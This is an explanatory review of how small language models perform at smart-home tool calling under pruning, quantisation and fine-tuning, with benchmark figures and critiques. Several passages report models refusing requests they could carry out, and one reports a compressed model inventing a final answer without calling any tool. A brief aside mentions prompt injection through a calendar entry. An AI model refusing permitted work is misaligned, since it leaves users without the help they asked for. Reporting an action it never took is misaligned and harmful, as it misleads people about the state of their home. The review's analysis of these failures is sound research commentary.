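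Li and colleagues sorted the errors of GPT-4o, a large cloud model, into three groups. In 43.39% of the failed requests, the model overlooked something in the description of the home. In one example, it had to lower a media player's volume by 3 from 28 and wrote 20 instead of 25. Format errors occurred in 34.39%, and in 27.93% the model refused something it could have done, such as dimming a light to 50% when the light was off. The shares total more than 100% because a request for several devices can fail in several ways.

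The mix of errors changes with the type of request. When GPT-4o failed on a valid request for one device, about half the errors were false refusals, 42% were format errors and 8% came from overlooking something. These shares can't be applied to a small model. Qwen2.5-7B almost never refused impossible requests, so false refusals probably didn't make up half its errors on valid ones.

Some of the format errors are also debatable. Li and colleagues mark GPT-4o wrong for writing `set_mode("fan_only")`, with quotation marks around the mode, instead of `set_mode(fan_only)`. A slightly more tolerant parser would accept both. The answer key also has faults. Masood and colleagues dropped 1,310 of HomeBench's 15,476 test requests when adapting them because the expected answers were inconsistent.

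Newer small models do better, as long as requests are worded like the benchmark's. Masood and colleagues gave HomeBench's prompt to an untuned Qwen3.5-4B, released in 2026, and it answered 78.8% of the original requests correctly. Those requests name the room, the device and the value. When the researchers had GPT-5 rephrase them in everyday speech, keeping all the details, accuracy fell to 42.4%. For requests that state only a wish, such as "It is too bright in the kitchen", accuracy was 19.6%.

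Accuracy also falls as the number of devices in a home grows. In *SMH-Bench*, Qwen3.5-4B completed 55.1% of tasks in small flats with five or six devices, 43.6% in homes with about 35 and 26.4% in a house with 135. The 9-billion-parameter version fell from 59.8% in the small flats to 33.6% in the large house. With more devices, the model has more wrong candidates to choose from, and with hundreds of tools, choosing the right one is itself difficult. The tasks are harder than HomeBench's because they include scheduled actions, remembered preferences and conditions such as dimming only the lights above 80%. But even for simple commands to one device, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 73.3% in the small flats to 50% in the large house.

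Both small models improved when they could look up devices one at a time and see the result of each command. Qwen3.5-4B rose from 45.9% to 56.5% overall, and Qwen3.5-9B from 49.2% to 64.3%. The smaller model used about 8,300 tokens per task this way, up from 1,200, which would mean a long wait on a cheap hub.

Three case studies in *SMH-Bench* show how a model can understand a request and still fail. In the first, a user asked for a bathroom water heater to start heating. The model found the right heater and read the schema of its start_heating function, which requires a mode, a quantity of water and a temperature. But it supplied only the mode, so the simulated home rejected the call.

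In another case, the user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever a sensor detected somebody. The model inspected the sensors several times, asked the user to confirm a detail about which ones were available, and never created the rule. In the last case, the user asked the model to make a reception room welcoming for guests, with lights, air conditioning and music. The model was limited to ten calls. After finding four lights, it used six calls to inspect individual devices, adjusted one light and ran out of calls.

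*SMH-Bench* also gives error counts, but only for four large models, which differ in whether they ask too much or act too readily. When GPT-5.4 had the whole home described in its prompt, 27.9% of its errors came from asking when it should have acted, and 11.6% from acting when it should have asked. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 5.5% and 18%. The difference seems to depend on how each model's developer trained it.

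### What a model loses first when it shrinks

Comparing models of different sizes is an imperfect way to learn what size does, because their training may differ too. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) instead shrank the same models by pruning, which removes whole parts of a network, such as layers or channels within each layer. The researchers, who work on Alexa at Amazon, pruned three Qwen models of 4 and 9 billion parameters by 10% to 50%. They then fine-tuned every version on the same 50,001 smart-home examples and tested it on HomeBench and two other collections.

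They divided each call into four parts. For "dim the bedroom light to 50", the device is the bedroom light, the operation is set, the argument is brightness and the value is 50.

Mild pruning did almost no harm. At 10%, seven of the eight combinations of model and pruning method lost less than 0.6% in accuracy. Further pruning led to a steep drop, and at 50% the average losses were:

| Part of the call | Loss of accuracy at 50% pruning |
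|---|---|
| Device | 24.2 points |
| Operation | 21.1 points |
| Value | 20.7 points |
| Argument name | 14.5 points |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning damages the device and value in a call before it damages the operation and argument names. They reason that operations and argument names come from a short list that recurs in every home, so fine-tuning can store them in the model's weights, while the device and value differ with every request and the model has to pick them out of the prompt.

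The evidence is stronger for the device than for the value. On Amazon's own dialogues, the heaviest pruning lowered F1 by 28.7 points for the device but only 12.9 for the operation. The losses for the value and the argument name were nearly the same, at 21.5 and 20.9 points. On a third collection, made from requests for Home Assistant, the gap between value and argument name was 0.1 points.

If the pattern holds outside the home, a heavily shrunken model at the small company could still write a restart_server call but would more often name the wrong server, an error that no format check would catch.

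Heavy pruning also changed how the models failed. The unpruned Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of the HomeBench requests that it could have carried out. After the researchers removed half the network, these false refusals rose to 56.2% if they had cut a block of layers and 80.8% if they had cut channels. The channel-pruned version also declined 99.9% of impossible requests, so a developer who tested only those would have thought it nearly perfect.

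Zhang and colleagues suggest that refusing is easier because the model doesn't have to specify a device or a value. The training data may also contribute. In about two fifths of HomeBench's training requests, the only correct answer is a refusal, always in the same words, and no single device call is nearly as common. A model that can no longer find the right device could therefore do fairly well in training by refusing.

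The untuned Qwen2.5-7B did the opposite and acted on every impossible request. Small models don't necessarily act too readily or too cautiously, and their training examples strongly influence which way they err.

A good model built with 2 billion parameters may well beat a 4-billion model pruned to half its size. Pruning did little harm to one larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Removing 70% of its experts changed its accuracy by a statistically insignificant 0.37%. The pruned model still had about 12.5 billion parameters, which is too many for a cheap hub.

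### Storing the same model in fewer bits

Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each parameter less precisely, usually in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at 16 bits and 3.5 GB at 4. Prejzner (2026) points out in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* that nearly everyone who runs a small model on ordinary hardware uses a quantised version. Test results at full precision therefore describe a model that few people run at home.

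Prejzner tested three Polish language models with 7, 8 and 11 billion parameters at six levels of precision. The 67 tasks involved five weather tools with English names, while the requests were in Polish. None of the models declined steadily as the number of bits fell. All three collapsed between 3 bits and 2:

| Model | Success at 3 bits | Success at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 71.6% | 4.5% |
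| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 46.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 22.4% | 1.5% |

At 2-bit precision, the two models failed in different ways. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote too much, with a median of 9,100 tokens per failed task. In 37 of its 64 failures, the 11-billion-parameter model skipped the tools and invented a final answer at the first step. A home assistant that made this error would say the door is locked without having sent a command.

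Prejzner compressed the models after training. A developer can also train a model to work at low precision from the start, so the collapse doesn't show how well Needle 2 works with its two-bit weights.

Reducing precision from 8 bits to 4 has no consistent effect, in the evidence so far, on models of the size people run at home. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B twenty tasks in which a tool temporarily failed and the model had to recover. On tasks that both versions of Qwen could complete when no tool failed, the 8-bit version scored anywhere from 50 points lower to 35 points higher than the 4-bit version, depending on which of five prompts Hu used.

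The scoring mattered as much as the prompt. With one prompt, 8-bit Llama led by 28.3 points when the program accepted slightly malformed calls, but trailed by 15 when Hu scored the same outputs strictly. Twenty tasks are too few to measure a small effect reliably, but enough to show that a comparison made with one prompt and one parser may not hold with a different prompt or parser.

A stable success rate can also hide a growing number of errors. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, mostly with 26 to 35 billion parameters, on simulated customer service. Reducing Gemma-4-31B from 16 bits to 4 lowered the share of completed tasks only from 66.7% to 65.4%, but calls to tools that weren't on its list rose from 19.5% of all calls to 38.3%. Almost all of these calls were to the same wrong tools as before.

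The success rate hardly moved because the test allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the model usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues counted only conversations with at most two failed calls as successes, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. The stricter rule is closer to the conditions of a home assistant that runs the first call it gets. If that call is to a tool that doesn't exist, it does no damage, but the user has to ask again.

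Only two of the ten combinations of model and task showed a clear increase in errors at 4 bits, and Qwen3.5-9B, the one small model, showed no clear increase. At 16 bits, only 0.61% of its calls were to tools that weren't on its list, so there were few errors for quantisation to multiply. A high error rate at 16 bits didn't always lead to a clear increase either. Another Gemma-4 model's rate rose only from 19.3% to 23.1%, too small a change to rule out chance.

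## Fine-tuning a small model on the calls it will have to make

Most of the models in these tests got information about the tools only from the prompt. Task-specific fine-tuning trains a model on requests paired with their correct calls, which also stores tool names, formats and recurring choices in its parameters.

### The argument for a specialist

Erdogan, Lee and colleagues argued early on, in *TinyAgent* (2024), that large models use much of their size to memorise facts about the world, most of which an assistant that books meetings doesn't need. A small model has little room for general knowledge, but a single application requires the same few decisions repeatedly, with different details. If training concentrates on those decisions, the model's lack of general knowledge shouldn't matter much.

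"TinyAgent: Function Calling at the Edge" tested this with 16 functions on a Mac, such as sending an email or creating a calendar entry. GPT-4-Turbo, a leading cloud model at the time, wrote 80,000 training examples, and the whole data set cost about $500. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of a model with 1.1 billion parameters from 12.71% to 78.89%, and that of a model with 7 billion from 41.25% to 83.09%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 79.08%. As expected, the larger model's lead over the smaller one shrank, from 28.5 points to 4.2.

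Those models are now obsolete, and the measure of success was lenient. Erdogan and colleagues counted a plan as a success if it used the right functions in the right order. Their definition doesn't include the functions' arguments, so a plan that sent a text message to the wrong person could count as a success.

Google divides tool use into two skills, syntax (knowing how to write a call) and intent (judging when and why to use a tool). It fine-tunes small models mainly because they have fewer parameters in which to hold that judgement.

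Some of the judgement also depends on the organisation. *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* (Ji, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks about the travel policy. An untuned model may search the web because its general training didn't include the fact that this company keeps the answer in its own files. Similarly, the small company with three servers might want the model to respond to "the site is slow" by checking the load figures, and never by restarting a server. A few dozen training examples could teach a model that rule, but so could one sentence in the prompt, which is easier to change.

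Fine-tuning has an advantage over a longer prompt when the hardware is slow. Google points out that a model trained on its tools can work from shorter descriptions of them, so the processor has less text to process before each call.

Google recommends FunctionGemma for applications with a defined set of actions, such as smart home controls or media playback, and only if the developer is ready to fine-tune it.

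### From a list of requests to training data

Liquid AI's *Fine-tuning LFM for a local Home Assistant* follows one project from the first measurement to the trained model. Liquid AI develops the model and has a commercial interest in it, but the account is unusually frank and includes what didn't improve.

The assistant has six tools. Five switch lights, set the thermostat, lock doors, report the state of a device and activate scenes. The model should call the sixth, intent_unclear, to refuse a request that is ambiguous, incomplete, off topic or about an unsupported device. Because a refusal is also a tool call, the program receives it in the same format as any other call and can respond with a suitable question.

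Before training anything, Liquid AI wrote a test covering seven kinds of task (the five device functions, refusals, and requests that need several tools), four ways of phrasing a request and three levels of difficulty. These make 84 combinations, and every one that makes sense has at least one task, for a total of about 100. Working through the combinations helps a developer think of requests they might otherwise miss, such as a thermostat request that never mentions temperature. Ordinary code checks whether the home ended up in the right state or, for refusals and status questions, whether the model made the right call.

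The untuned LFM2-350M, with 350 million parameters, passed 28 of the 100 tasks. The larger LFM2.5-1.2B passed 71, and the cloud model gpt-4o-mini passed 93.

Writing hundreds of training examples by hand is slow, so Liquid AI had gpt-4o-mini generate 500 of them, spread across the same grid. The danger is that a generated example may repeat a test request, in which case the model could pass that test from memory. Liquid AI used four filters, three of them against this danger:

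1. The instructions to gpt-4o-mini list every test request and tell it not to reproduce any.
2. A program discards exact copies and examples that match part of a test request.
3. The program splits each remaining request into overlapping three-word chunks and discards it if it has too many chunks in common with a test request.
4. The assistant itself tries each remaining example, and only those for which it makes the expected call stay in the training set.

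The third filter divides the number of chunks that two requests share by the number of distinct chunks across both, and discards the example if the result is above 0.5. "Turn off the kitchen light" contains three chunks: "turn off the", "off the kitchen" and "the kitchen light". "Turn off the kitchen lamp" shares the first two. The two requests have four distinct chunks in total, so the result is 2/4 = 0.5 and the example stays. The filters therefore catch copies, but a test request can still differ from a training request by only one word.

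Liquid AI's diagram names gpt-4o-mini as the model in the fourth filter, so the same model writes the examples and checks them. The check removes many of its careless mistakes. But if gpt-4o-mini misreads a certain kind of request the same way both times, the wrong example passes the filter. If it labels a difficult request correctly but gets it wrong during the check, a good example is lost. The filter therefore discards some examples that are hard for gpt-4o-mini, but Liquid AI doesn't report how many.

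The order of the examples can also ruin a training run. If a file lists every example for one tool and then every example for another, and the developer trains on the first half and tests on the second, the model is tested on a tool that was missing from its training data. Ji recommends shuffling the file unless its examples are already mixed.

### What training changes inside the model

Training compares the model's probabilities with the correct call, one token at a time. If p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first correct token, p₂ the probability it gives to the second, and so on, the training loss for one example is

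**loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)**

This equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes the whole call correctly. It is zero if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and grows as those probabilities fall. The training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this for the next batch of examples. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

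Training can greatly reduce the loss without correcting the important mistake. Suppose the correct call for "two degrees cooler" has 25 tokens, one of which is the temperature, 19. Before training, a model might give the correct temperature a probability of 0.2 and each of the other 24 tokens a probability of 0.7. The loss is then 24 × 0.357 + 1.609 ≈ 10.2. If training raises the probability of each of the other 24 tokens to 0.99 but leaves the temperature at 0.2, the loss falls to 24 × 0.010 + 1.609 ≈ 1.9. The loss has fallen by more than 80%, but the model still gives wrong temperatures a total probability of 80%.

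Ji shows a loss curve that drops steeply at the start and interprets the drop as FunctionGemma rapidly learning when to use each of two search tools. That may well be right, but most of the tokens in those calls belong to the search query or the format, and a single curve can't show how much of the drop came from choosing the right tool and how much from learning the wording.

The loss also doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.3, the loss is the same whether the likely mistake is choosing the wrong lamp or leaving a door unlocked.

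Changing every parameter takes a lot of memory, because the training program has to keep several extra numbers for each one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that. The bulk of a model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix W₀ as it is and learns a correction to it, the product of two much thinner matrices:

**W = W₀ + BA**

If W₀ has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains 4,194,304 numbers. At rank 16, B has 2,048 rows and 16 columns, while A has 16 rows and 2,048 columns. Together they contain 2 × 2,048 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many. B starts filled with zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ permanently, as Liquid AI did, which leaves the model no larger or slower than the original.

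Every column of the correction BA is a mixture of the same 16 columns of B, which limits the changes it can make. Such a correction is probably enough for a few recurring decisions. But it applies to every request, including those the model already handled well, so training on lamps can change how the model handles locks.

### What Liquid AI got for $1.50

Liquid AI trained LFM2-350M with LoRA for five epochs on a rented graphics card, which took a few minutes and cost about $1.50. The score rose from 28 to 47.

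| Kind of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lights | 25.0% | 87.5% |
| Scenes | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Doors | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Several tools | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Device status | 0.0% | 30.0% |
| Thermostat | 0.0% | 18.8% |
| Refusals | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(The percentages are hard to reconcile with the totals. Only three kinds of task scored above zero before training, and the total could reach 28 only if door tasks made up about two fifths of the test.)

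On lights, the tiny model caught up with its teacher, gpt-4o-mini. That is impressive for $1.50, but mistakes with lamps and scenes do the least harm. The model was no better with doors than before, and it still failed more than four in five thermostat tasks. A household that weighted errors by their harm would find a much smaller improvement than the rise from 28 to 47.

The model also failed every refusal task before and after training. One request was to dim the living room lights to 30%, although the tool can only switch them on or off. Another was "Turn it on", with no indication of what. Liquid AI blames a shortage of refusals in the training set and recommends generating a new set with many more. This explanation is plausible, but Liquid AI doesn't report a score for a model trained on the new set. Too many refusals could also do harm. The pruned models declined most of the requests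 they should have carried out.

Even after fine-tuning, the smaller model scores 24 points below the untuned 1.2-billion-parameter model. Liquid AI ran the larger model at 4-bit precision, so its parameters take up roughly 600 MB, compared with about 370 MB for the fine-tuned model. Anyone with enough memory for the larger model would have done better to use it than to fine-tune the smaller one. Fine-tuning the larger model might have been better still, but Liquid AI's results don't cover that.

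The company distil labs, which sells fine-tuning, reports much higher scores with the same six tools. Its *Distil-Home-Assistant-FunctionGemma* reports that fine-tuning raised FunctionGemma's score from 38.82% to 96.71%. Its *distil-lfm25-home-assistant* reports a rise from 63.2% to 96.7% for LFM2.5-350M, a newer version of the model that Liquid AI trained. LFM2.5-350M had already reached 96.1% after the first epoch.

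Its staff wrote 50 conversations by hand, each with two to five requests, and used GPT-oss-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, to expand them into thousands of examples. GPT-oss-120B itself scored 92.11%, less than either of the models fine-tuned on these examples. All these percentages would fit a test of 152 calls, where each fine-tuned model would have got seven more right than GPT-oss-120B.

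There are at least two likely reasons for the gap between distil labs' results and Liquid AI's. One is that distil labs trained on thousands of examples and Liquid AI on 500. Another is that distil labs' task is easier in one respect, because its prompt tells the model to leave out any value the user hasn't given. If somebody says "set the thermostat", the model calls the thermostat tool without a temperature, and an ordinary program asks for the number. Liquid AI leaves that whole decision to the model, which has to refuse the request.

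A third possibility is that the test was very similar to the training data. distil labs doesn't describe the test set. If it came from the same 50 conversations, the 96.7% figure measures how well the models learned the style of those conversations. The models might do worse with a family that talks differently.

### FunctionGemma and the two search tools

Google's best-known result for FunctionGemma, the rise from 58% to 85%, comes from a dataset of phone commands called Mobile Actions. Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions* lists the dataset's seven functions: turning the flashlight on, turning it off, creating a contact, sending an email, showing a place on the map, opening the Wi-Fi settings and creating a calendar event. Each example contains the tools, the current date and time, a request and the expected calls.

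By this measure, fine-tuning cut errors by nearly two thirds, from 42% of requests to 15%. These are Google's own figures for its own model. The test requests were new to the model but came from the same collection as the training requests, and going by their descriptions, three of the seven functions need no argument. The model still got 15% of requests wrong even though this is close to the best case for a specialized model, with a short, fixed list of actions that are the same on every phone.

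Google has also published an exercise small enough to check by hand. A company's assistant has two search tools, one for internal documents and one for the web, and has to choose between them. Google wrote 40 requests, trained FunctionGemma on 20 of them for eight epochs and tested it on the other 20. The score rose from 2 to 16. Google prints every output, so it is possible to count what went wrong:

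| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right tool | 2 | 16 |
| Refusal | 14 | 0 |
| A question to the user | 1 | 0 |
| Both tools | 2 | 0 |
| Only the wrong tool | 1 | 4 |

Before training, FunctionGemma's main problem was refusing requests it could handle. When asked how to request a new monitor, it responded that it couldn't help with hardware requests and could only search company documents and project data, even though the question called for such a search. Training on 20 examples eliminated these refusals.

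But misrouted calls rose from one to four. In all four, the model sent a programming question to the internal search, although Google's answer key assigns it to the web. One of the questions asked for best practices for writing a Dockerfile, a set of instructions for packaging software. Google argues in its introduction to the exercise that a company would usually want to check its internal documents first for a question about Python best practices, so the model's choice arguably follows that policy better than the answer key does.

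A search in the wrong place wastes a few seconds. The same change would be less welcome with locks or servers, because an assistant that refuses too often is annoying but leaves the door as it was. Whether training has reduced the total harm depends on the effects of the new mistakes, which a rise from 2 to 16 doesn't measure.

Google's exercise checks only the name of the tool. When an employee asked how to get paystubs from the portal of ADP, a payroll company, the trained model searched for "paystubs API portal access codes", which was counted as correct. Another answer counted as correct has a stray Chinese character at the end of the search query. Neither flaw would affect a web search much, but a server name with one letter changed may belong to a different machine or to none.

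### The largest claim

In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues at AWS fine-tuned OPT-350M, a very small model that Meta released in 2022. They trained it for one epoch on 187,542 examples from ToolBench, a collection built around more than 16,000 functions from real web services. Each example shows the model how to write a short line of reasoning, name an action and give its input.

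On 1,100 test requests, the model had a pass rate of 77.55%. ToolLLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, reached 30.18% in the better of two configurations. ChatGPT reached 26.00% and Claude 2.73%. Jhandi and colleagues attribute the lead to specialisation. They argue that most of a large model's parameters serve general language and become a liability when the task is to write a precise call. This is a much stronger claim than that of Erdogan and colleagues, who argued only that a specialised model can do without the extra knowledge.

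The 77.55% pass rate is not a reliable guide to how the model would perform in a home or a server room. ChatGPT decided whether each solution passed, by majority vote over at least four readings. The evaluation didn't require running the calls, so a solution could pass because it looked right. Jhandi and colleagues don't report a score for OPT-350M before fine-tuning, so the gain from fine-tuning is unknown.

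Specialisation can't be the whole explanation either. ToolLLaMA had also been fine-tuned for tool calls, and it still finished 47 points behind a model one twentieth its size. The results by task type are also odd. ChatGPT's pass rate dropped from 33% on single-tool requests to 5% on the set of 100 that combine several tools, while OPT-350M's rose slightly, from 78.5% to 80%. The harder tasks may really have been no harder for the small model, but it seems at least as likely that its answers passed because they had the form the judge accepted. Jhandi and colleagues acknowledge that their training data and evaluation are closely tied and that the model may not work as well with other tools.

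AWS didn't develop OPT-350M, but it does rent out the computing service on which the researchers trained it.

### Five models and 55,000 examples

An academic study from April 2025, *Small Models, Big Tasks* (Kavathekar, Donakanti and colleagues), reports more mixed results. It compared fine-tuning with putting three worked examples in the prompt, using five models with 1.3 to 3.8 billion parameters that had done well at writing code. The 60,000 requests covered fields from finance to entertainment, with 55,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. Fine-tuning used LoRA at rank 8 and ran for two epochs.

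| Model | Readable output, three examples in prompt | Readable output, fine-tuned | Exact match, three examples in prompt | Exact match, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 89.4% | 99.4% | 46.8% | 80.7% |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | 0% | 99.6% | under 1% | 83.3% |
| Phi-2, 2.8 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Code 3B | 0.6% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

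The two models that learned the format made large gains on a reasonably strict test. Fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder named 99.2% of the required functions, so nearly all its remaining errors were wrong arguments or extra calls. This fits Zhang and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning stores recurring names more easily than changing values.

The other three models didn't produce any readable calls after training on 55,000 examples. Kavathekar and colleagues looked at 200 unreadable outputs from untuned models and found that some contained a correct answer followed by a new, unrelated request. If this also happened after training, the cause may be that the training set-up failed to teach the models to stop, not that they lacked capacity. Cutting off the text after the first complete call might have recovered some of the answers. Kavathekar and colleagues decided against such repairs because they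 saw no consistent pattern in the outputs.

Kavathekar and colleagues also tested the models with a string of random characters added to each request. They call this prompt injection, though the term normally means slipping instructions into text that a model reads, such as a calendar entry that contains an order to unlock the door. With examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-Coder's exact-match accuracy fell from 46.8% to 33.8% when the characters were added. After fine-tuning, it fell only from 80.7% to 78.7%, and Phi-3-mini's fell from 83.3% to 82.1%.

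This is evidence that training makes a model less sensitive to noise, such as a garbled word from a speech recogniser. It doesn't show that training protects against an attacker, because random characters contain no instructions and so don't test whether the model can tell a user's instructions from an attacker's.

Fine-tuning lost most of its advantage when the researchers moved the models to the kind of hardware they were meant for. They converted the models to 4 bits and ran 100 of the test requests on a development kit with a phone processor. Fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder and fine-tuned Phi-3-mini each got 32% exactly right, while untuned DeepSeek-Coder with three examples in its prompt got 40%. DeepSeek-Coder took about a minute to answer and Phi-3-mini about two, which is far too slow for switching on a light.

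Lower precision alone probably didn't cause this. Without training or examples, DeepSeek-Coder wrote readable calls for 7% of requests on the server but 40% on the phone hardware, and there is no reason for lower precision to make a model so much better at writing readable calls. Something else must have changed too, perhaps the software that runs the model or the markers for the start and end of a message. With 100 requests, some of the difference between 32% and 40% could also be chance.

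Other researchers have kept the gains after compression. Birkmose and colleagues, at Aalborg University, fine-tuned models on synthetic smart-home data and found that the 16-bit and 8-bit versions remained highly accurate on hardware without a graphics card. Erdogan and colleagues continued training their models under simulated 4-bit precision, and the 1.1-billion-parameter version scored 80.35%, compared with 80.06% at 16 bits. The practical lesson is to test the compressed model on the actual device, because that is the version that will control the heating.

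### Training on wrong answers as well as right ones

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model only correct calls. Preference training shows it two answers to the same request, a chosen one and a rejected one, and trains it to favour the first. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, the loss for one pair is

**loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p⁺/p₀⁺) − ln(p⁻/p₀⁻)])**

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities the model gives the chosen and rejected answers, and p₀⁺ and p₀⁻ are the same probabilities before this training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds to the preference. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

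The method looks well suited to devices, because a developer could pair the correct call with the mistake that would do the most harm. When the employee asks to restart web-2, the chosen answer restarts web-2 and the rejected one restarts db-1. The two calls differ only in the server name, so the model has to learn to pick the right server.

Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *TinyLLM*, instead built their pairs from ALFRED, a set of household tasks within a larger collection called AgentBank. They used the collection's answers as the chosen ones. For the rejected answers, they ran TinyLlama-1.1B on the same tasks and checked by hand that its answers were consistently worse. This saves labor because it turns existing training data into pairs without people having to rank anything. But a very weak model's answers tend to be obviously wrong, and learning to avoid them may do little to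 help a model choose between 18 °C and 19 °C.

Haque and colleagues don't report a score for the model they trained with DPO, so there is no way to tell from their results whether that training helped. They describe their earlier results with ordinary fine-tuning as "not particularly impressive", also without figures. The 65.74% accuracy in their summary, which they attribute to "hybrid optimization", is the score of xLAM-2-3b, a ready-made model that other developers had trained for tool calls. Their tables are also inconsistent about which model some of the scores belong to. One lists 35.25% on conversations with several turns for Qwen3-4B, and another lists the same figure for xLAM-2-1b.

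The results for ready-made models provide a useful check on the case for specialist models. TinyAgent-1.1B, which reached 78.89% with its 16 Mac functions, scored 19.70% on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool calls. The untuned Qwen3-0.6B, a newer model about half its size, scored 45.76%. TinyAgent-1.1B's low score is unsurprising, because it wasn't built for that test and was trained on a different output format. It scored 100% on the part of the leaderboard where the right response is to make no call, but 0% on every kind of call in the same set of tests. It therefore probably got the 100% because it couldn't write a valid call in the required format at all.

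## How fine-tuned models cope with changed homes, new tools and impossible requests

The main objection to task-specific fine-tuning is that a model may learn which command usually follows which phrase without learning to check the home it controls. If the thermostat was at 21 °C in most of the training examples, for instance, a model could always answer "two degrees cooler" with 19, ignoring the current setting in the prompt. It would still do well on a test drawn from the same examples, so a high score doesn't show that the model is subtracting from the current setting. The errors would appear when somebody turns the thermostat up to 24 °C, buys another brand or moves house.

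### The same requests in altered homes

Masood and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on about 22,000 HomeBench requests, most of which GPT-5 had reworded. Exact-match accuracy rose from 49.5% to 89.7% on test requests that came from the same 100 homes and followed the same sentence patterns as the training requests. Even on requests that state only a wish, it rose from 19.6% to 77.1%.

The researchers then changed the homes or their descriptions in nine ways. The fine-tuned model scored 69.8% on these requests and the untuned one 45.1%. Fine-tuning was still well worth having, but its benefit shrank from 40 points to 25, and it depended heavily on what had changed:

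| Change | Untuned | Fine-tuned | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same home described in another format | 45.0% | 91.0% | 46.0 |
| Home enlarged to between 300 and 1,000 operations | 55.0% | 95.0% | 40.0 |
| New names for rooms or devices, or a second device of the same type | 57.0% | 91.5% | 34.5 |
| Commands in another system's notation | 30.5% | 60.0% | 29.5 |
| The same words in two slightly different homes | 55.1% | 79.9% | 24.8 |
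| A device with an operation removed or added | 37.5% | 62.0% | 24.5 |
| Missing or unknown information about what a device can do | 12.5% | 24.5% | 12.0 |
| An entirely new home | 55.5% | 67.0% | 11.5 |
| A relative change that may go past the device's limit | 47.5% | 47.0% | −0.5 |

The paired homes test the objection most directly. Both homes in a pair get the same request, but the correct answers differ, for instance because one home lacks the device. A model that ignored the home would give the same answer twice and score at most 50%. The fine-tuned model scored 79.9%. If it got at least one answer right in every pair, it must have got both right in about 60% of them (0.60 + 0.40/2 = 0.80). If it got both wrong in some pairs, that share would have to be higher to produce the same score. The fine-tuned model therefore took the home into account in at least about three pairs out of five.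 By the same calculation, the minimum for the untuned model is only one in ten.

Larger homes did not hurt the fine-tuned model's performance either, although the untuned model had performed poorly in them in *SMH-Bench*. The requests stayed the same when devices were added, so many of the new devices may have been easy to rule out.

The last row of the table fits the objection much better. A request for "five degrees warmer" is fine when the thermostat is at 21 °C, but at 27 °C it means 32 °C, which is above the 30 °C limit, so the model should refuse. Training made no difference to these requests. If about half of them stayed within the limit, a score of 47% is roughly what a model would get by adding the numbers and never checking the limit. Ordinary code can do the addition and check the limit, which is how Masood and colleagues' own system, Trail, reached 99.5%.

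The prompt partly explains the result for command notation. In one version, `living_room.light.set_brightness(40)` becomes `hue.living_room.light.setLevel(pct=40)`. The prompt lists the new form for the affected room but keeps the old form for all the other rooms and in its worked examples. A model that falls back on the old notation therefore matches most of what is in the prompt. The call would usually fail without doing anything.

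The model should have refused when information was missing, but it failed to do so three times out of four. HomeBench's training set contains many refusals, so a shortage of them can't explain this. However, those refusals concern devices and functions that the home doesn't have. In the new test, the home has the device, but the prompt omits the operation or marks it as unknown. The instructions tell the model to refuse when something doesn't exist but don't mention unknowns, so attempting the command is defensible. It is probably the better choice for a lamp, but not for an oven.

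The row for new homes matters most to a company that sells a home assistant to the public. These 20 homes had unfamiliar rooms and device types, such as sprinklers and pet feeders, and often two or three lights in one room. The untuned model did slightly better in them than in the homes used for training, so they were probably not much harder in themselves. But fine-tuning added only 11.5 points in the new homes, compared with 40 in the training homes.

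Masood and colleagues designed both Trail, which chooses from the current device registry, and this test, which concentrates on changes to that registry. They also gave most categories equal weight, although a family buys a second lamp far more often than it switches to a new command notation. The 69.8% is therefore a poor forecast for any particular household. The comparison of tuned and untuned Qwen is more trustworthy, since neither was the system they were promoting.

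### Tool names learned by heart

A tool can also keep its name but change what it does. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 examples of map searches and calculations, then rewrote the description of a familiar tool to forbid its use. After 800 training steps, the model's accuracy on this test was 50.4 points lower than with unchanged tools, compared with a drop of 29.8 points for the untuned model. In another test, they changed the factor in a calculation tool's description from 0.5 to 0.1, and the fine-tuned model tended to keep using the old factor.

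A software update could cause the same problem in a home. If a light's brightness scale changes from 0–100 to 0–255, a model that still writes 50 for "half brightness" makes a call that passes every format check but sets the light to about 20%.

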